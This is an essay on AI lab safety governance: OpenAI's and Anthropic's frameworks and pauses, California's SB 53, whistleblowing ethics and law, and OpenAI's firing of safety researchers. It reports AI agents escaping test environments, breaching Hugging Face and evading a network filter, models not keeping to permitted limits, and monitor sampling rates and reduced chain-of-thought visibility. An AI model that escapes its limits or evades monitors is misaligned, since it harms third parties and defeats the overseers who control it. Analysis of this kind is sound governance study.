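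A company's published safety framework can help an engineer who is arguing with her manager, because she can cite it instead of her own scruples. But the company can amend the framework when keeping to it becomes expensive, which it cannot do with the ACM or NSPE codes.

### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because it names who makes each decision. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so some details may have changed (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

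OpenAI's process begins with thresholds for the three kinds of capability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it would open a new route. In cybersecurity, for instance, a High model might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while a Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the analysis behind these thresholds.

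Staff then test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They start with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The advisory group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It makes an overall judgement rather than relying on the scores alone, and can ask for slower work, such as testing by outside experts.

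If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report in which they list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, and estimate the remaining risk. A model that crosses the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. If a model crosses the Critical threshold, safeguards are also required during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what they would be.

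The framework is too vague for the lab engineer to judge whether a monitor that checks one action in fifty is adequate. OpenAI lists AI monitoring of a model's actions among its possible safeguards, and suggests testing whether monitors catch harmful behaviour at a "high recall rate", meaning that they miss little of it. It gives no figure and describes the whole list as illustrative. If her monitor picks actions at random and never misjudges one it checks, it has a 2% chance of catching a forbidden act that takes a single step, but about an 87% chance of raising an alert during an attack with a hundred forbidden steps (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Her manager could cite the 87% as evidence of high recall, and she could use the 2% to dispute that.

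Once it has the Safeguards Report, the advisory group can recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

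The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. These powers are the only formal check on the chief executive in the process, and they work only if directors hear about a problem in time.

At OpenAI, the chief executive approves amendments to the safety framework unless the board steps in, so he can change rules that are supposed to constrain him. In April 2025, OpenAI amended the framework this way to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The company said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society.

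OpenAI has given itself permission to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

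No engineer can veto a decision at any of these steps. Engineers design and run the tests and can report a breach, so they influence what the chief executive reads. Anthropic comes slightly closer to giving one employee a veto. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve the company's reports on the risks of its models and any plans that depend on them, so the officer could in principle refuse to approve.

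If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The engineer who found the problem is not one of the people who must approve.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over four years.

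The promise was loosely worded. A fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 would be only 2% of its total if that total grew tenfold. The company could also provide the computing power evenly or leave most of it to the final year. Keeping the promise would have meant taking chips from products and from training new models. OpenAI's leadership decided how to allocate the chips, and no outsider had a right to check.

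The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and moved its members into other research groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never supplied the promised fifth. The evidence of a breach therefore came from former staff and a magazine, and no published records confirmed or refuted it.

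Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In August 2024 he described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This is arguably a bigger promise, because it is no longer limited to the chips of 2023. It is also harder to check, because OpenAI decides what counts as a safety effort. The original four-year period ends in mid-2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it is on track.

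Another disagreement about a safety team followed in 2026, when the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said the team remained. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, because a company can move most of a team's people without changing its name, or continue the team's work after dropping the name.

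### Scoring the promises to the White House

In July 2023, the same month as OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would develop their models safely and share what they learned about the risks. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, asked the original seven companies about progress on their safety commitments. Six gave details, and the seventh, Inflection, sent a general statement. The companies described security tests before release, watermarks for AI-generated content and rewards for people who found flaws, but none of the seven used the word "audit". OpenAI also mentioned its separate preparedness team.

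Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked this more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each of the 16 companies on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score in this area was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

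The rubric measures disclosure, which is not quite the same as keeping a promise. A company with excellent security would score zero if it described none of it, and it might have good reasons not to. OpenAI received its top score a year after it disbanded the Superalignment team and a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe, though a low score shows that the public can't check.

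The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade companies on broader evidence. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The institute favours much stricter limits on AI development than the labs do, so its standard is demanding. These grades predate the events of 2026.

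### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more explicit promise to stop in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Keeping this promise could have been very expensive, because Anthropic would have had to stop while its competitors carried on.

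Anthropic often adjusted the details before any pause was due. In October 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It extended the deadline to six months because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work.

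Anthropic made a more awkwardly timed change in May 2025, when it narrowed ASL-3, its standard for protecting powerful models from theft, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on such theft. That may be right, but an engineer who had been preparing to meet the old standard would have had an easier one to meet by the time it applied.

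The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 still included the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the policy committed Anthropic to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. So a missing safeguard would not automatically have stopped work.

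Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional commitment. Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could by cooperating. It argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

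This is close to the argument that Luegenbiehl and Davis make about individual engineers, who also risk losing work to less careful colleagues. They propose a code that everyone follows, while Anthropic makes conditional promises about highly capable models, which it defines as those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will delay such a model if it has a significant lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

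Anthropic's promise to pause applies only if every relevant competitor shows that its safeguards are strong, and this condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of showing this. All four would do so only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a single company that kept its safeguards secret would release Anthropic from the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but this gives an engineer much less to cite than a duty to pause would.

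Anthropic's reasoning is strongest if other labs would ignore a pause, and weaker if a pause would lead them to slow down too or persuade a government to act. Nobody had tested whether it would when the company dropped the clause. Anthropic changed its commitment before anyone found it in breach. It made the change openly, followed its own procedure and published its reasons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, so engineers can object but have no vote.

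Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the conditional promises. It guarantees a fully unredacted copy of each risk report to at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions promised one to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. The change still reduces the number of people who could notice omissions from the public version.

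### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The following month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited that attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity as signs of growing risk. It had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so the company's precautions still used a lot of compute after training resumed.

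On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which seems to have been the first public test of its commitment to halt development at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A short halt followed by new safeguards could satisfy OpenAI's framework. But the company designed the safeguards, judged whether they were good enough, and was rewriting the framework at around the same time, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it kept its rule or replaced it.

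On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. In September the Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

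OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It said a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

These rules would suit lab engineers better than the 2025 framework, because they cover the training run as well as the product. However, OpenAI says only that the advisory group "may" review its decisions, and the chief executive's authority appears unchanged. By 1 December OpenAI was describing the pause as a past decision that had hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

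Anthropic also stopped some work. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). It also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models (the first and usually longest stage of training) by six weeks, according to InfoCom.

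Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required either pause. The company had given up its duty to pause but could still choose to, and it did so both times. Its executives could presumably have ended each pause whenever they liked.

### Why the labs stopped

Competition puts pressure on these commitments. Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its pause clause, and OpenAI added an exception to its framework in case rivals were careless, before it had a Critical model. If Fortune's sources were right, Superalignment lost out to other uses of the same chips. Miller reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told senators her time on the board had taught her how fragile internal guardrails are when money is at stake.

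But both labs also gave up weeks of valuable work in 2026, and OpenAI gave up a product launch. Anthropic's pause came within about six months of February, when an observer might have concluded that it would never again pause to its own disadvantage.

Written promises only partly explain why these companies paused or held back models. Anthropic paused after removing its promise to pause. OpenAI's broadest pause followed agents escaping their limits, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because a test showed it had crossed a new capability threshold. The August pause most closely fits an existing written rule, but even that pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

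Incidents are probably the simplest explanation for OpenAI's decisions. Before an attack, an engineer who wants to delay a run may have to prove that the model could escape, but afterwards the person who wants to continue has to explain why another attack won't happen. An incident can shift the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet, while a policy document often does not.

Anthropic's six-week delay may be an exception, since the company says no incident prompted it. But the company had disclosed its own breaches during the summer, so outsiders can't easily test that claim.

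Fear of legal action may also have contributed to the pauses of August and September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI and later sued it. The lawsuit came too late to explain the pauses, but the company's lawyers could have seen the risk as soon as its agents attacked another business.

Offering shares to the public could make a company more or less cautious. The company has reason to avoid an accident, and to avoid hiding one from investors, but it also has reason to launch new products quickly, because investors want to see revenue grow. Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public, warned in an amended filing of 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*,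 which four advocacy groups brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, cites this warning as evidence of the danger.

OpenAI might also have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary commercial reasons, since customers would not want a model that ignores the limits of its task. A lab also loses less by pausing when a rival is pausing too. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it had to make these choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

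By December both companies were asking for common rules. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on AI capabilities that each company could cross only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They wanted to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published came from its own internal code, so outsiders could not verify them. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

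On this evidence, a framework works better for organising a pause that executives already want than for forcing one on them. The pauses of 2026 show that labs will make real sacrifices after something has gone wrong. Stronger evidence would be a lab stopping because of a test result alone, before any incident, while its rivals kept going. Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 clearly meets that description, and the evidence about Anthropic comes largely from the company itself.

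### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of these promises enforceable. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and tests its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and makes sure its staff carry out the process.

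A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Other provisions protect employees who report dangers.

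The law punishes a company for breaking its published rules but lets it write and change those rules. It was already in force when Anthropic removed its pause clause in February 2026. Breaching the published framework may now be illegal as well as embarrassing, so a manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who raises a breach. But the law may also encourage companies to write vague rules, because precise ones are easier to break.

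Companies can also keep their boldest commitments out of the document the law requires. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet California and EU requirements. The company said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A company may therefore have no duty under these laws to keep a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, although it could still get into trouble for misleading people about that promise.

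California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, will test some of this. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. The state says OpenAI missed signs before the July attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and has obstructed the investigation by withholding details.

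OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article notes that the 80 cases were losses of control that OpenAI itself had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

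The state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's title page cites the statutes for those claims rather than SB 53. But California courts let the state base an unfair competition claim on a breach of another law. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though a different way of counting could make it much larger. The court could also order OpenAI to hand over profits or change how it tests its models, which would probably matter more to the company.

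The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies may be the hardest to prove from public documents. The state would need to know what engineers reported before July, who read their reports and who decided to continue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. Many of the people who have that information work for OpenAI or used to.

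## Disclosing a danger outside the firm

An engineer whose employer rejects her warning can take it to a regulator, an external evaluator, a journalist or the public. This conflicts with her duty to be a faithful agent of her employer more than anything she could do inside the firm, because she gives outsiders information her employer wants to keep private. Philosophers disagree about when she may do this and when she must, and the law protects her only if she tells certain people about certain kinds of danger.

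### De George's conditions

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, developed the best-known test in the early 1980s, partly in an article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee may blow the whistle if three conditions hold:

- The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
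- She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern.
- If her superior did nothing effective, she has tried the other channels inside the firm, up to the board if necessary.

She has a duty to blow the whistle only if two more conditions hold:

- She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the danger is real.
- She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

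De George did not think Ford's engineers had been obliged to go public. In his view, engineers must do careful work and report safety problems to their managers, but need not insist that managers accept their standards. NSPE is stricter and requires an overruled engineer to notify an appropriate authority when life is in danger, whether or not she expects the authority to act.

De George's last condition has the odd result that an engineer has a weaker duty to speak out at a firm that ignores bad publicity than at one that responds to it, even if the first firm is more dangerous. De George could reply that morality cannot require an engineer to ruin her career for nothing, and that she is still free to speak out.

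### Davis's theory of complicity

Michael Davis, who sees codes of ethics as agreements among engineers, objected to De George's theory in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996). He argued that the theory doesn't fit real whistleblowers, who usually suffer a great deal and seldom prevent the harm they report. Many of them also reveal wrongs that caused no physical injury. If the duty to speak comes from preventing harm, it is hard to see why most of them had that duty.

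Davis thinks the duty comes from complicity. A whistleblower must speak because her own work would otherwise help her organisation do wrong. On his account, she has this duty if she learned what she knows through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes both that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to that wrongdoing unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

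Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified about the Challenger launch after the crew had died, so his testimony could not save them. Davis argued that he still had to speak because his silence would have made him a party to his company's wrongdoing.

The two theories can give different answers about the same lab. Suppose the engineer who doubts her lab's monitor has a colleague who maintains the payroll software and has seen the test results. De George could hold that the colleague must speak, if the evidence is good enough and speaking would work. Davis would probably not, because the colleague's work contributes so little to the training run. On Davis's theory, the engineer who helped build the monitor has a much stronger duty to speak, even if nobody is likely to listen.

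Davis's requirement that the engineer's beliefs be true is awkward in practice. An engineer can have excellent reasons to think her lab is doing wrong and still be mistaken, so she cannot be certain before she discloses that she has a duty to do so.

### The case for confidentiality

An AI lab has better reasons for secrecy than many companies. An engineer who publishes the details of a security flaw may help someone exploit it before the lab can repair it. Spies also target model weights and training methods. A leak could spread the danger it was meant to expose, because rivals may copy a technique that makes models more capable but harder to monitor.

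Trade secrets also help fund research. If any employee could justify giving a lab's methods to a competitor by calling them dangerous, the lab would have less reason to develop them, and probably less reason to let its safety staff see them. Teams need some trust too, because engineers are more likely to write frankly about a failed test if they don't expect a newspaper to publish their notes.

These are good reasons to limit what an engineer discloses and to whom, but they rarely justify complete silence. She could tell a regulator that the monitor checks one action in fifty without explaining how the model works. The argument from trust also partly supports her, since colleagues will hide problems from each other if they expect the company to punish anyone who reports one.

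### Where AI risk strains these theories

Ford's engineers had crash tests, but an engineer at an AI lab may be worried about a model that does not exist yet, so she can seldom show that it "will" do serious harm. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, Mikita Balesni wrote publicly before OpenAI dismissed him that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. If he was right, the danger easily outweighs any trade secret. But De George says engineers have a duty to disclose only if a reasonable, impartial observer would agree with them, and such an observer could not check Balesni's figure.

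Narrower warnings are easier to check. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from members of Congress about one such warning. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In late October 2026, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. To persuade an outsider before July, the two employees could have proposed a similar test on earlier runs.

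De George also assumes that the employee can show her evidence to someone. At a lab, the documents that would convince an impartial observer are often documents she has promised to keep secret. An external evaluator could be that observer, but the lab decides what the evaluator may see.

The danger may also break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment and had told the government. They think it unclear whether any law would have protected her, since American protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. Davis's account raises a similar difficulty because it requires serious moral wrongdoing. Taking a 2% risk of disaster may be seriously wrong, but people at the same lab can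 reasonably disagree about that.

De George's third condition also takes time to meet. If the lab engineer gives her manager, the safety team, an executive and the board a week each, she will need four weeks, but the training run takes three. A sensible version of the condition would let her skip any step likely to end after the danger arrives.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. VentureBeat's *More openai researchers slam company on safety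 call for right to warn* reproduced the letter in full.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
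- It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff take concerns to these bodies or to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is close to De George's view that an employee should try internal channels first. The signatories added that employees should remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. The other principles require less than critics might suppose, since an engineer could follow the third without revealing any secrets.

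Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That criticism is fair if the letter is treated as evidence of danger, but weaker if the letter is treated as evidence of the confidentiality problem, because people who say a contract bars them from speaking can hardly prove it by breaking the contract. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been ready to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

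An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. Both are internal, so they met only part of the second request.

### What the law protects in December 2026

A protected disclosure is a report of danger or wrongdoing that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Three sets of rules already matter to lab engineers, and Congress is considering a fourth.

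| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Civil action, including an injunction, and lawyers' fees |
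| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of a law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, lawyers' fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the firm | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit for reinstatement, back pay and damages |
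| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and others who learned of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | An internal channel, a public authority, or in some cases the public | Set by each member state, with the burden of proof on the employer |

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that made fewer people eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards. The final text excludes contractors and most of a lab's technical staff. Protection for reporting a catastrophic risk is also narrow, because the term covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

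"Illusion" seems too strong, though, because the two Californian laws work together. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks for catastrophic risk, so breaking one can breach state law. Any employee who reasonably suspects such a breach could report it to the attorney general under section 1102.5, whatever her job. The laws still leave a gap for an engineer outside the safety staff who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule. The engineer who doubts her lab's monitor may well be in that position.

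Both Californian laws make retaliation easier to prove than it is in an ordinary employment claim. The employee has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. SB 53 also bars developers from enforcing contracts that would prevent a covered disclosure. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but it too does not cover dangers that are legal.

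The federal bill would close much of this gap because it covers a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the danger is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would give whistleblowers up to six years to bring a claim but would not pay them rewards.

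Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of several proposals. They support its ban on clauses that commit employees to private arbitration before any dispute has arisen. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed an amendment adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It goes further than American law in that it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act on her report in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the confidential reporting channel run by the European Commission's AI Office, but a European court probably could not get her job back.

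No American law in the table protects an engineer who takes her concern to a journalist or an external evaluator, even though the evaluator may be the outsider best able to tell whether she is right.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni jointly led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Jasmine Wang, on reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes while solving a problem. The three argued that these notes offer a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that companies should preserve it. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI, Wang as a programme manager, and OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026.

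The most detailed account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at several labs discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

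By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak became METR's main technical contact at the company. People familiar with the work told the Journal that its scope caused friction. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he worried that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

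On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

In September OpenAI's security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked to see their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him Signal messages set to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Journal first reported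 them.

### What the researchers and OpenAI say

On 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied leaking to The Information and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with external organisations. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's access or end its work.

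Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings about the loss of monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI's explanation to him was that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share its contents.

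OpenAI's research leaders answered in a statement on 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) published in full. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also praised the researchers' work and agreed with the letter about the need to preserve monitoring. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe it.

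Both sides agree that OpenAI wanted Korbak to work with METR, that he and Greenblatt used Signal, and that the company examined the researchers' phones. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that the use of Signal was only one reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself, so its objection to her conduct remains unclear.

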